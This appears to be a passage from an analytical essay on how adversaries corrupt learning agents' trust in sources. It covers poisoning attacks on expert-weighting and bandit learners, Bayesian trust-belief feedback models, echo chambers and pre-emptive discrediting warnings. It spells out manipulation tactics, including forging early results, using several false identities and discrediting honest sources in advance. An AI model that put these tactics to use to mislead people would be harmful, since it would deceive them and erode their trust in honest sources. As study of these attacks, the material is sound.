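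The adversary couldn't raise the ratio much above one by arranging the decoys more cleverly. The agent's true errors exceed those visible in its record by at most the number the adversary hid, and the adversary must falsify an entry for each error it hides. The standard guarantee for exponential weighting keeps the visible errors below about 1,600 in the smaller example, so the loss is at most the total number of falsified entries plus 1,600.

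Whether the theorem is a concern in practice depends on what limits the adversary. Someone who pays for each fake rating is limited by the total number, and saves no money by faking ratings instead of submitting false reports. An intruder who already controls the log can alter entries without paying, but may have to keep the changes to each source small enough to escape notice. When the limit is per source, the choice between exponential weighting and elimination makes a large difference to the damage the intruder can do.

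*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) measures falsification differently, by adding up the largest change to any source's entry in each round. By that measure, the decoy attack has a C of 145,000 instead of 1,000, and the loss is again about half of C. The paper's adversary is also weaker. It can alter the record, but the true errors are random, with a fixed average rate for each source, so it can't arrange for a decoy to be wrong exactly when the agent trusts it.

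Amir and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a standard method, multiplicative weights with gradually shrinking penalties, loses at most on the order of ln K/Δ + C more than the best source. Here Δ is the gap in error rate between the best source and the next best. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and the agent doesn't need to know C or Δ. No rule can avoid the dependence on C. Suppose one of two sources is always right and the other is always wrong. An adversary can record both as right for the first C rounds, and the agent will lose C/2 by guessing between them.

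The two papers' results are more consistent than their formulas suggest. In both, if an agent sees a record for every source in every round, its loss is at most roughly proportional to the total amount of falsification. The reuse argument fails for such an agent because new entries arrive as fast as it uses the old ones.

### Where one forged entry costs many errors

Even an agent that sees every outcome can be slow to correct itself if it gives too much weight to early records. Amir and colleagues compared two ways of shrinking the penalty for errors over time. The robust version applies the current penalty to the whole record, so old and new errors count equally. The other keeps each error's original penalty, so an error in the first round counts ten times as much as one in the hundredth.

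Suppose one source is wrong 45% of the time and another 55%, and for the first 100 rounds an adversary records the better one as always wrong and the worse one as always right. If the agent weights all entries equally, the better source makes up the difference in about 1,000 further rounds, and the agent makes about 110 more errors than it needed to. If the agent weights early entries more heavily, recovery takes about 10,500 further rounds and the agent makes about 1,060 extra errors, or nearly 11 for each falsified round. In general, weighting early entries more heavily leads to extra errors on the order of C/Δ instead of C, unless the designer tunes the penalties to the attack in advance. On honest records it does about as well as equal weighting, and in the simulations it did slightly better, so a designer who tested only on honest data might well choose it. Sima and colleagues' result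 about adjusting penalties without a reset also concerns rules that favor early entries, and their proof doesn't directly cover equal weighting.

A more common cause of amplification is that agents use their estimates more often than they check them. In the example of the two sources, suppose the agent learns the outcome of only one decision in ten. It still has to record 1,000 errors before it gives up on the worse source, but it now makes about 10,000 errors in the meantime. Each forged failure therefore causes ten wrong decisions. The reuse argument holds in this case, and the amplification factor is the number of uses per check.

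Trust that carries over to new topics has the same effect. An agent may check a source's restaurant tips every week but never find out whether its medical advice was sound. If the agent keeps a single reliability estimate for both, only the restaurant tips can correct a forged record, while the damage accumulates in medicine too. The new topic may also matter more, as the invasion of France mattered more to the Germans than a convoy. The theorems leave out this difference because they count every error as 1.

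The harm is amplified most when the attack itself prevents the agent from seeing further outcomes. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied learners that choose one option at a time and see only the result of that choice. Computer scientists call these bandit problems, after slot machines, and websites use such learners to select news articles and advertisements. The options could also be sources, if the agent consults one at a time and finds out only how that one did.

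In one simulation the learner had two options, whose results averaged 0.1 and 0. It normally chose the one with the better record, but in round t it chose at random with probability 1/t, to keep testing both. The attacker wanted it to choose the worse option. Each time the learner tried the better one, the attacker lowered the result just enough to keep that option's average below the other's. Over 10,000 rounds the learner chose the worse option 9,994 times, compared with six times without an attack. The attacker altered only results of the better option, so it falsified only about six results in total.

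Jun and colleagues proved that the total amount of falsification this attack needs grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, while the number of wrong choices grows linearly. The attacker doesn't need to know beforehand how good each option is. But the attack works only by making the better option look worse. Once that option looks bad, the learner stops choosing it and never sees the results that would correct its estimate. An attacker who instead inflated the worse option's results would have to falsify a result in nearly every round, because the learner would keep choosing that option and therefore keep checking it.

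A learner that explores more deliberately is no safer. Jun and colleagues also attacked a rule called UCB, which gives uncertain options a bonus so that it returns to those it has tried least. Under attack, it chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it chose that option only 156 times. A single large falsification near the beginning lowered the better option's average so much that the bonus took an extremely long time to compensate. As Jun and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker must be able to alter a result by any amount. A site that accepts only ratings from one to five stars would limit the damage from each forged result, though the attacker could still falsify every rating that the learner collects for the better option.

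The less a learner loses on honest records, the less falsification it takes to ruin it. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) discusses a 2022 theorem that establishes this for a broad class of bandit problems in which the learner doesn't know how much falsification to expect. If a learner's losses on honest records grow with the square root of the number of rounds, which is a typical guarantee, falsification of the same order can make its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an attack of size 1,000 can do this to a learner that makes a million choices. An efficient learner quickly gives up on options that look bad, so the adversary only has to falsify the few tests the learner makes of an option before dropping it.

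Some learners try to compensate for rarely testing an option by scaling up its results. If they choose an option one time in a hundred, they multiply its result by 100, which gives the right answer on average when the record hasn't been falsified. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that an adversary can wait for those rounds to falsify the result, and the learner will then multiply the falsification by 100 as well. It proposes an estimation method that doesn't scale results up in this way.

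None of these methods helps if the adversary can falsify as much as it likes. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) builds on the known result that no bandit learner can withstand enough falsification using the record alone. It lets the learner check the authentic result in some rounds and examines how many checks are necessary. Checking every round would make the attack harmless but is usually impractical. The learner can also verify only the option it has just chosen, so it must return to a source it distrusts before it can discover that the bad record was forged.

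## How trust and belief can reinforce each other's errors

An agent that keeps finding out whether reports were accurate can eventually recover from a forged record. On many questions it never finds out, and it may fall back on belief-based learning, which means checking reports against what it already believes. Experiments suggest that people do this spontaneously. The agent's trust and beliefs then depend on each other, so a mistake in one can cause a mistake in the other, which makes the original mistake worse.

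### Learning about a claim and its source together

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this kind of learning. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which answers at random regardless of the facts. The agent starts with a probability that the claim is true and a probability that the source is reliable, and updates both with each report. If the agent gives the source a one-in-three chance of being reliable, and a randomizer affirms a claim half the time, a report changes the agent's belief in the claim as much as a report from a source known to be right two-thirds of the time. The worst the agent can conclude about a source is that its reports are worthless, in which case it ignores them.

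Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, used a richer model called Laputa, which also allows for anti-reliable sources. The agent considers every reliability x between 0 and 1, and a curve τ(x) represents how plausible it finds each one. The mean of the curve, T, is its trust in the source. If b is the agent's belief that a claim is true, a report that the claim is true changes the belief to

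b′ = T·b / (T·b + (1 − T)(1 − b))

and changes the curve to

τ′(x) = τ(x) · (x·b + (1 − x)(1 − b)) / (T·b + (1 − T)(1 − b)).

For a denial, the same equations hold with b replaced by 1 − b, the belief that the claim is false. If the agent knew that the claim was true, b would be 1 and the second equation would multiply the curve by x, which would be outcome-based learning. Belief-based learning uses the agent's current belief in place of the outcome.

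The equations produce four combinations:

| | Source trusted (T above 0.5) | Source distrusted (T below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Report agrees with the agent's belief | Belief strengthens, trust rises | Belief weakens, trust rises |
| Report contradicts the agent's belief | Belief weakens, trust falls | Belief strengthens, trust falls |

Two of these combinations sustain themselves. When a trusted source agrees with the agent, the agent's belief and its trust in the source both grow. When a distrusted source contradicts the agent, the agent's belief and distrust both grow. An agent can't avoid the problem by starting out neutral about a source, because at T = 0.5 no report from that source changes its belief.

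### Three false reports

Olsson designed the model to study groups of inquirers, but its equations also show what an adversary could do to an agent that follows them. Suppose a claim is true, but the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in it and never finds out whether it is true. The agent's initial trust in each source is the Beta(2,1) density, τ(x) = 2x, which has a mean of 0.667. An adversary denies the claim three times, and then an honest source affirms it five times.

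| Report | Belief in the true claim | Trust in the source that reported | Belief if trust stays at 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's 1st denial | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2nd denial | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3rd denial | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Honest source's 1st report | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 2nd report | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 3rd report | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 4th report | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
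| 5th report | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The first denial doesn't affect the agent's trust in the adversary, because the agent has no opinion to compare it with. But it makes the agent lean towards the false answer, so each further denial agrees with what the agent already believes, and the agent's trust in the adversary rises to 0.75.

The honest source starts with the same trust, but its reports contradict what the agent now believes with 90% confidence. The first report shifts that belief a little and greatly reduces the agent's trust in the source. After the second report, that trust is below 0.5, so the agent treats the third as evidence against the truth. By the fifth, the agent's belief is further from the truth than it was before the first honest report. An agent that never revised its trust would have returned to a belief of 0.5 after three true reports.

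The adversary has made the agent distrust the honest source without ever mentioning it, and this distrust carries over to other subjects. Suppose that after the honest source's third report, the agent faces an unrelated question and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each answer. A true report from the honest source would lower the agent's belief in the right answer to 0.41, while a lie from the adversary would raise its belief in the wrong one to 0.75.

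The adversary gains its advantage by speaking first. If the honest source makes its three reports before the adversary makes its three denials, the agent's belief ends at 0.82 instead of 0.18. If the two sources alternate and the adversary begins, it ends at 0.37.

The Bovens–Hartmann model gives a milder result. Applied one report at a time, with starting values that give the first report the same weight, it also takes belief to 0.10. The honest source's first three reports then raise belief to 0.18, 0.20 and 0.21. The honest reports never lower belief in the truth, but their effect soon becomes very small, and belief stalls at about 0.22.

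### What the simulations found

Hahn and colleagues tested Olsson's equations on isolated agents that each heard ten reports from one source. They varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of settings. Some agents revised their trust after every report, starting from Beta(2,1), and others kept it at 0.66.

Agents that revised their trust ended with errors very similar to those of agents that did not, and did slightly worse when the source was highly reliable. Neither kind coped with sources that were usually wrong. Olsson's equations can represent such an anti-reliable source, but an agent that starts with some trust cannot detect one, because a consistent liar keeps agreeing with the belief that its first reports created.

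Accurate background knowledge helped somewhat. When the researchers told the agents how often claims of this kind were true, those that revised their trust did better than those that didn't, and their estimates of the sources also improved, though their errors were still large over much of the range. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the description published with a simulation of this strategy, likewise concludes that the strategy fails systematically in unfavorable conditions and can beat a fixed guess only when background knowledge is accurate enough.

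von Sydow and colleagues then placed 50 agents in a network, in which each could receive evidence from the world and also hear from its neighbours. The claim was always true, and each agent's evidence had a reliability of 0.33, 0.66, 0.80 or 0.90. For each value, the researchers ran 100 simulations of 50 steps with agents that revised their trust, and again with agents that didn't. Every agent also had an isolated twin, which received the same evidence from the world but heard from nobody.

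Agents that communicated and revised their trust learned fastest at first. Agents that communicated with fixed trust later caught up, and visibly overtook them when the evidence had a reliability of 0.66. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust split into two camps with opposite beliefs. The split was stable because each camp had come to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own side. When the evidence had a reliability of 0.33, the groups moved towards the false answer, as expected.

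The isolated agents with fixed trust were slow, but von Sydow and colleagues argue that they would outperform the others in the very long run if their evidence is right more often than not, because no feedback can lock them into an error. The simulations didn't run long enough to confirm this.

A group can also become certain without any evidence. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, describes an earlier simulation of 1,000 groups whose members talked only to one another. Their trust in each other averaged 0.75, and their average belief in a claim began just above 0.5. After ten rounds, almost everyone was certain that the claim was true. To reverse this result, an adversary would only need to move the average belief slightly below 0.5 before the conversation began.

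Changes in trust aren't the only cause of the splits. Critics of Olsson's interpretation simulated 285 kinds of group in Laputa, and all polarized to some degree, most completely. When the critics turned off trust updating, groups still polarized, but more slowly. Olsson attributes the polarization to learning from expectations, combined with the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. That fits the worked attack, in which true reports do harm only once trust has fallen below 0.5.

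### How disagreements line up

Agents may also judge how reliable a source is on one subject by its views on another. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) simulates this with agents that resemble doctors choosing between two treatments. One treatment is known to work half the time. The other works more often, but the doctors don't know that. In every round, each doctor gives the treatment it thinks is better to some patients and shares the results with everyone.

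The doctors discount results from colleagues who disagree with them. If a doctor had given some result a probability of P beforehand, and a colleague then reports it, the doctor's confidence that the result really occurred is

1 − d·m·(1 − P), or zero if that is negative.

Here d is the distance between the two doctors' beliefs and m is the strength of mistrust. When the doctors agree completely, d is 0 and the one receiving the report accepts the result as certain. When d reaches 1/m, the formula gives P again, so the report has no effect. Beyond that distance, the doctor treats the report as evidence that the result did not occur or, in another version of the model, ignores it.

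Weatherall and O'Connor gave each agent two unrelated problems of this kind and measured d across both. Suppose m is 2, so influence ends at a distance of 0.5. Two agents hold beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7 on the first problem, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. The distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.6²), or 0.61, so neither learns from the other, even about the first problem, where they nearly agree.

The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. As mistrust increased, groups became more likely to split permanently, and the splits on the two problems lined up more closely than they did when agents judged each problem separately. Agents came to hold the same beliefs as their allies on both problems, although nothing connected the beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this may help explain why views about climate science go together with views about gun ownership in the United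 States, but they don't rule out a common cause such as ideology.

Greater mistrust also led to fewer true beliefs, except at very low levels, where it helped slightly. Only the agents that favour the better treatment keep testing it, and the doubters discount their results. The doubters also stop testing it themselves, like the bandit learner that abandons a good option after a few forged results, although no results are forged here.

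### Grading sources against one's own reasoning

In these models an agent compares a source with its own belief about a single claim. An agent that follows a news outlet for years can instead compare the outlet's reports on hundreds of claims with its own reasoning. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models agents that do this. Small biases in their reasoning still cause large differences in whom they trust, even though random mistakes should average out over many claims.

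Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as a correlation with the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The agent's own reasoning has an accuracy of a, which is low, because few people can work out the extent of global warming or election fraud for themselves. It also has a slant of s, its correlation with the position that one political side would like to be true. A source has an accuracy of A and a slant of S. Over many topics, the correlation between the agent's reasoning and the source's reports approaches

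a·A + s·S.

The agent never sees the truth. It knows that its reasoning is noisy but assumes that it has no slant, so it attributes the whole correlation to accuracy. It divides by a, and its trust in the source becomes

A + (s/a)·S.

Because the agent knows that its own reasoning is poor, it expects even a perfect source to agree with it only weakly. It therefore reads a slightly higher correlation as a sign of much greater accuracy. Here are some invented figures for an agent with an accuracy of 0.1 and a slant of 0.08:

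| Source | Accuracy | Slant | Correlation with the agent's reasoning | Agent's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| Slanted the agent's way | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| Slanted the other way | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.044 | −0.44 |

The agent ends up trusting a poor source on its own side more than a good neutral one. It judges an equally poor source on the other side to be wrong more often than right. The slant that causes these errors accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the agent's reasoning. More data wouldn't help, because the agent's estimates approach these mistaken values in the long run.

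The slant is small in absolute terms, but its effect depends on its size relative to the agent's accuracy, and here it is 80% of that accuracy. An agent with the same slant and an accuracy of 0.5 would trust the friendly source at only 0.33. The result is most worrying for subjects that people have almost no ability to judge for themselves, which are also the subjects on which they most need sources.

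Gentzkow and colleagues also let the agent be unsure how accurate its own reasoning is. Suppose it knows which position each political side takes and has access to a source whose accuracy and slant are in the same proportion as its own, with no other noise. The source agrees with the agent more closely than it would if the agent were unbiased and had an accuracy of 0.1. Since the agent won't consider that it has a slant, it must conclude that its accuracy is at least √(0.1² + 0.08²), or 0.128. If it settles on that figure, it trusts the like-minded source completely and a perfectly accurate one at only 0.78. The biased learning makes the agent overconfident even though it didn't start out that way.

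Seeing a variety of sources sometimes corrects this, but it can also make it worse. In one example, agents have three noiseless sources, of which one is perfectly accurate and two slant strongly in opposite directions. If the agents have only a mild slant and follow one source each, they all choose the accurate one and agree. If they see all three, each can blend the accurate source with the one on its own side to match its own slant, and they disagree. Agents with a stronger slant choose the partisan source on their own side when they follow only one, and seeing all three reduces their disagreement.

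### Disagreement without any bias

The agents in Gentzkow and colleagues' model go wrong because they don't doubt their own reasoning. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies agents without this fault. Two agents see the same endless series of public signals and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start with different beliefs and are slightly unsure what the signals mean.

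For example, suppose two agents see many reports about a claim, and 70% of the reports affirm it. Both agents think there is a 95% chance that such reports are right 70% of the time, and a 5% chance that they are wrong 70% of the time. The reports fit two explanations equally well: the claim is true and the reports are usually right, or the claim is false and they are usually wrong. More reports in the same proportion don't help the agents tell which explanation is correct. An agent that initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true ends at 95%, while one that began at 1% ends at 16%.

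In this example, the gap would close if both agents became sure enough that the reports were normal. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that greater certainty does not always close the gap. Two agents can have arbitrarily small doubts about what the signals mean and still end up in lasting disagreement, even though each is almost sure that it will itself learn the truth. The share of affirming reports never exactly matches what an agent expected, so its conclusion depends on how it compares explanations that it considered very unlikely, and two agents can compare those differently.

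The result depends on the kind of doubt. In the main example, agreement breaks down if the probability of surprising cases falls off slowly, as under a Pareto distribution, but holds if it falls off quickly, as under a normal distribution. If the doubts are small, the two agents nearly agree for a long time before they diverge, so the theorem does little to explain disagreements that appear early.

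In the worked attack, false reports cause the agent to misjudge a source. Here the agents receive no false reports, but interpreting the reports differently is enough to keep them in disagreement. An adversary could therefore target how people interpret a source's reports, for instance by warning them in advance that the source reports the opposite of the truth.

### What an adversary would have to supply

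None of these models contains an adversary that tries to corrupt an agent's trust. In the simulations by Hahn, von Sydow and their colleagues, sources err at random at a fixed rate, and even the anti-reliable ones don't choose when to lie. Some of Olsson's simulated groups include members who tend to give false reports, but these members don't act strategically. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents all share genuine results, and the signals in Acemoglu and colleagues' model come from a fixed process. Gentzkow and colleagues come closest, in an extension where media outlets choose their slant, but the outlets choose it to attract an audience, whether or not it misleads people. The models therefore show that trust and belief can go wrong together without an adversary, but they don't measure how effectively an adversary could cause this.

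To manipulate an agent that follows Olsson's equations in this way, an adversary would need a question without a known outcome, some initial trust, and the chance to speak before honest sources do. It would also have to make its repetitions look like separate pieces of evidence. If the agent recognized the second and third denials as copies of the first, its belief would stop at 0.33, and one true report would bring it back to 0.5. The adversary could avoid this by using three false identities. One denial from each would lower the agent's belief to 0.11, and the agent would then lose trust in a single honest source that contradicted them, as before.

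An adversary could exploit the rule in Weatherall and O'Connor's model without mentioning the subject it cares about. To discredit a reliable source, it would publicize or invent that source's disagreement with the audience on another subject. To promote an unreliable source, it would have that source agree with the audience about everything else. But agents that simply stopped mistrusting those who disagree with them would be defenceless against propagandists. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that mistrust can help a community when some members are trying to spread falsehoods.

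An adversary could exploit Gentzkow and colleagues' model in two ways. It could create a source that matches a slant the audience already has, as the profit-seeking outlets do. It could also tamper with the standard the agent uses to judge other sources. According to Gentzkow and colleagues, that standard could be the agent's own reasoning, but also what the agent's mother says, the Bible, scientists, or a news outlet in which the agent has extraordinary faith. In the invented example, a slant of 0.08 in this standard was enough to make the agent rank a bad source above a good one. An adversary that controlled the standard could shift the agent's trust in every slanted source at once.

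An agent can't protect itself by trusting nobody in advance. Gentzkow and colleagues show that without a trusted source to compare others against, it could never rule out that a given source is always right, always wrong or unrelated to the truth.

### Whether these agents are rational

Olsson argues that polarization can be rational, because his agents apply Bayes' rule at every step. His critics reply that the agents ignore higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good their own reasoning is. In his 2020 paper, Olsson answers that the groups would still polarize if their agents took this evidence into account the way the critics propose. He adds that polarizing discussions often bring a group's members closer to the truth overall.

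The worked attack gives a different reason to doubt that the agents are fully rational. Once a report has arrived, the agent's beliefs about the claim and the source should no longer be independent. If the claim is true, the adversary is probably unreliable, and if it is false, probably reliable. Olsson's equations keep only one number for the claim and one curve for each source, so they discard this connection after every report.

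An agent would avoid the trap if it considered every combination of the claim's truth and the sources' reliabilities. The three denials would lower its belief in the claim to 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, and three true reports would then raise it to 0.33, 0.43 and 0.50. It would end up with a trust of 0.58 in both sources, which seems right, given that it has heard three reports on each side and knows nothing else. It would reach the same final estimates if the reports came in a different order.

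The same six reports lead Olsson's agents to 0.18 or 0.82 depending on who speaks first, although the order contains no information about whether the claim is true. This looks like an error, so von Sydow and colleagues call the agents naive Bayesians and treat the equations as a heuristic. The shortcut is understandable, because keeping the connection between trust and belief means remembering who said what on every open question, which is hard for a person and can take a program a lot of computation.

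Distrusting a source because it says something surprising can be reasonable. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so unlikely that the recipient should suspect a scam. The paper models an agent that assigns some probability to the official account of how its information arises and the rest to an alternative account. It shows that such an agent can display a form of confirmation bias while following Bayes' rule exactly. An observer who sees only that an agent discounts unwelcome news therefore can't tell whether it is reasoning badly.

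Complete rationality would therefore protect an agent from an adversary whose only advantage was speaking first, but it wouldn't help if the agent's initial assumptions about a source were wrong on a question that no evidence could settle.

### Breaking the loop with verified outcomes

A few verified outcomes can make a large difference to an agent that uses Olsson's equations. Suppose that before the attack, the agent confirmed that some of the honest source's reports on other questions were correct. Each confirmation multiplies the curve for that source by x. The adversary then makes its three denials, which take belief to 0.10 as before, and the honest source replies.

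| Verified reports by the honest source | Belief after its 1st true report | After its 2nd | After its 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

One verified report is enough to change the direction in which the belief is moving, and one more true report takes it past 0.5. The agent doesn't have to catch the adversary lying, which is useful because a patient adversary would tell the truth whenever it expected a check.

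Verification works less well once the agent already distrusts the honest source. If the agent checks the source only after its third report, when trust in it is 0.41, one successful check raises trust to 0.52. The next true report then moves the agent slightly toward the truth, but it also lowers trust in the source again, and later true reports move the agent away from the truth. Two successful checks only delay this. The agent needs three before further true reports bring it back to the right answer. Once it distrusts the source, the agent also has little reason to check, since it thinks it already knows how reliable the source is.

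The agent might instead learn the truth about the disputed claim. That would correct its belief, but not necessarily its trust. An agent that kept only its current estimates would still rate the honest source at 0.41 and the adversary at 0.75. If it had also kept a record of who reported what, it could rescore both sources from the beginning. The honest source, with three correct reports, would then be rated 0.83, and the adversary, with three false ones, would be rated 0.33.

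Seeing outcomes would also let the agents in Gentzkow and colleagues' model compare sources directly with the truth instead of with their own faulty standard. They could then tell a source with an accuracy of 0.8 from one with an accuracy of 0.2 after roughly a dozen topics. An agent with an accuracy of 0.1 would need around a thousand topics if it compared the sources with its own reasoning, even if that reasoning had no slant.

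An outcome reveals less about a source's honesty when the world is less predictable. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer simulated a player who watches a magician toss a coin and tries to work out how biased it is. The magician knows the bias and makes misleading predictions, while the player sees every toss and revises its trust in the magician. The player soon lost trust in a magician who told outright lies, which are false predictions made when the magician is certain of the result. Partial lies, in which the magician predicts the less likely result, sometimes come true. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a magician who always predicts tails is right about 30% of the time. Partial lies did less harm than outright lies at first but more in the long run, because the player kept listening to the magician.

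## Discrediting outside sources, or the agent's own judgment, in advance

The adversary in the worked attack on Olsson's agents discredited an honest source without mentioning it. An adversary can also attack a source openly, before it speaks, by telling the agent that anyone who denies the claim is lying or corrupt. Philosophers have studied such warnings and gaslighting, which leads people to distrust their own memory or judgment.

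### Not hearing outsiders and not believing them

People can miss the truth because they never hear from those who know it. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses the term "epistemic bubble" for a network that leaves such people out. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear about every new opera but not learn that their country is sliding into fascism. Nobody has taught this person to distrust political reporters, so reading a decent newspaper would fix the problem.

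An echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for this difference in trust. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of conservative American media, especially the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media and gave listeners counter-explanations for opposing views. Members may hear outsiders every day, but they have already learned not to believe them.

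Some researchers have called worries about echo chambers overblown, because liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time there. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since people can read a newspaper without believing it. That seems right, but it also means that showing how common echo chambers are would require measuring trust. Nguyen relies mainly on Jamieson and Cappella's study and on examples.

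### How a warning blunts a denial

Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and some critics are about to comment on it. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that someone has bribed the critics. If so, they will deny the claim whether or not it is true. If they are honest, they will deny it only if it is false.

The chance of a denial is therefore 0.3 if the claim is true, and a denial is certain if the claim is false. A denial multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.3, which lowers its probability to 0.23. If a warning has first raised the chance that the critics are bought to 0.8, the same denial multiplies the odds by 0.8, and the probability falls only to 0.44.

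| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the critics are bought, before they speak | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the claim after they deny it | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Chance that the critics are bought, after they deny it | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The denial also makes the critics look more corrupt. Bought critics always deny the claim, whereas the agent expects honest ones to deny it only half the time, so a denial doubles the odds that the critics are bought. The effect is stronger if the agent already believes the claim. At a starting belief of 0.9, a denial after the warning raises the agent's estimate of the chance that the critics are bought from 0.80 to 0.98 and lowers its belief in the claim only to 0.88. If the claim is false, honest critics can't avoid this suspicion without affirming something untrue.

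The critics' denial also gives the agent more reason to trust the warner. Suppose the agent reached the figure of 0.8 by giving a 71% chance that the warner knew the critics were bought and a 29% chance that the warning was empty talk. The warner predicted the denial, so the 71% rises to 79%, and the agent will give the warner's next claim more weight. Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will call its members lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the followers have some reason to trust their leader more.

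A conspiracy theory strengthens the warning by covering many critics at once. If the agent thinks each of ten critics has independently sold out with probability 0.8, ten denials lower the claim's probability to 0.10. If it instead thinks a single paymaster controls either all of them or none, ten denials count as one and the claim's probability stays at 0.44. Nguyen notes that an echo chamber can discredit climate scientists by attributing all their testimony to one source.

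In these examples a denial always lowers belief in the claim, if only slightly. Nguyen argues that hearing outsiders can strengthen an echo chamber's beliefs. This requires the agent to think that critics are more likely to deny the claim if it is true than if it is false. The Pizzagate theory, which held that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria, has this structure. Guilty conspirators would certainly deny such a claim, while innocent people might ignore it. If the agent thinks innocent people would deny it 60% of the time, a denial raises the agent's probability for the claim from 0.5 to 0.625.

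### How much a warning should count

Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that it can be rational to give later evidence less weight because of such warnings. Anyone justified in accepting a speaker's claim is also justified in trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence, which includes the warning. Begby also discusses warnings that accuse no one of corruption, such as statements of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". In 2015, for instance, the broadcaster Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on an inherited recession, but that the real causes were technology and the cost of doing business. A speaker who mentions the opposing view and rejects it seems to have already taken it into account.

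Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that predicting disagreement has no such effect. If a passer-by says that it is 2 PM but that others may say it is 4 PM, the listener should become less sure that it is 2 PM. The same is true if a passer-by gives an opinion on abortion law and mentions that others disagree. A professor of constitutional law can reasonably make the listener discount what people in a bar say later, but only because the listener already trusts the professor more than them. If the professor warns that other professors in the field disagree, the listener learns that the experts are divided.

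Butzer concludes that the listener should count the disagreement as soon as the speaker announces it. In the worked example, suppose the speaker reliably predicts that the critics will deny the claim but says nothing about their motives. The listener should immediately lower the claim's probability to 0.23. The denial itself should then change nothing, because the listener has already fully accounted for it.

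This is a good reply to the O'Reilly kind of warning, the only kind Butzer addresses. It doesn't remove the effect of accusing the critics of corruption, which kept the claim at 0.44. But that effect also depends on how much the agent already trusts the warner. If the agent gives a stranger only a 10% chance of knowing that the critics are bought, the stranger's warning raises the probability that they are from 0.30 to 0.37, and a denial still lowers the claim to 0.27.

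Butzer describes a different objection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Suppose two equally good experts will each warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one the listener meets first. The listener's conclusion shouldn't depend on the coin. Begby agreed that the warning has no force in this case, but suspected that order may matter when evidence concerns the reliability of other evidence. Begby also pointed out that a speaker can achieve a similar effect after a critic has spoken, by saying, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?"

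The worked example suggests that the order of the denial and the warning matters only to agents that take the shortcut of storing belief and trust separately, as Olsson's agents do. If the critics deny the claim first and an equally strong warning follows, an agent that remembers why it lowered its belief in the claim to 0.23 will raise it to 0.44. An agent that takes the shortcut will trust the critics less but leave its belief at 0.23, so the warner has to speak first to deceive it.

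### Fair and manipulative warnings

Some warnings are correct, such as the warnings that tobacco companies funded research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. If there really is a 0.8 chance that someone has paid off the critics, an agent that hears no warning will give their denials too much weight. The arithmetic is the same for a true warning and a false one, so it can't distinguish fair discrediting from manipulative discrediting.

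Nguyen distinguishes warnings by whether they respond to the actual quality of the sources. Echo chambers discredit outsiders simply for being outsiders. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and untrustworthy, but the same belief would mislead someone in a healthier society. According to *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby, 2022), Jennifer Lackey holds that a good echo chamber reliably leads its members to the truth and a bad one leads them away from it. Both tests are reasonable, but an agent could apply them with confidence only if it already knew which sources were reliable.

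Butzer instead asks whether the listener had good reason to trust the warner. An agent can assess that more easily, but it only establishes whether the listener is rational, not whether the warning is fair. An adversary that has spent years building an honest track record can give a dishonest warning to a rational listener.

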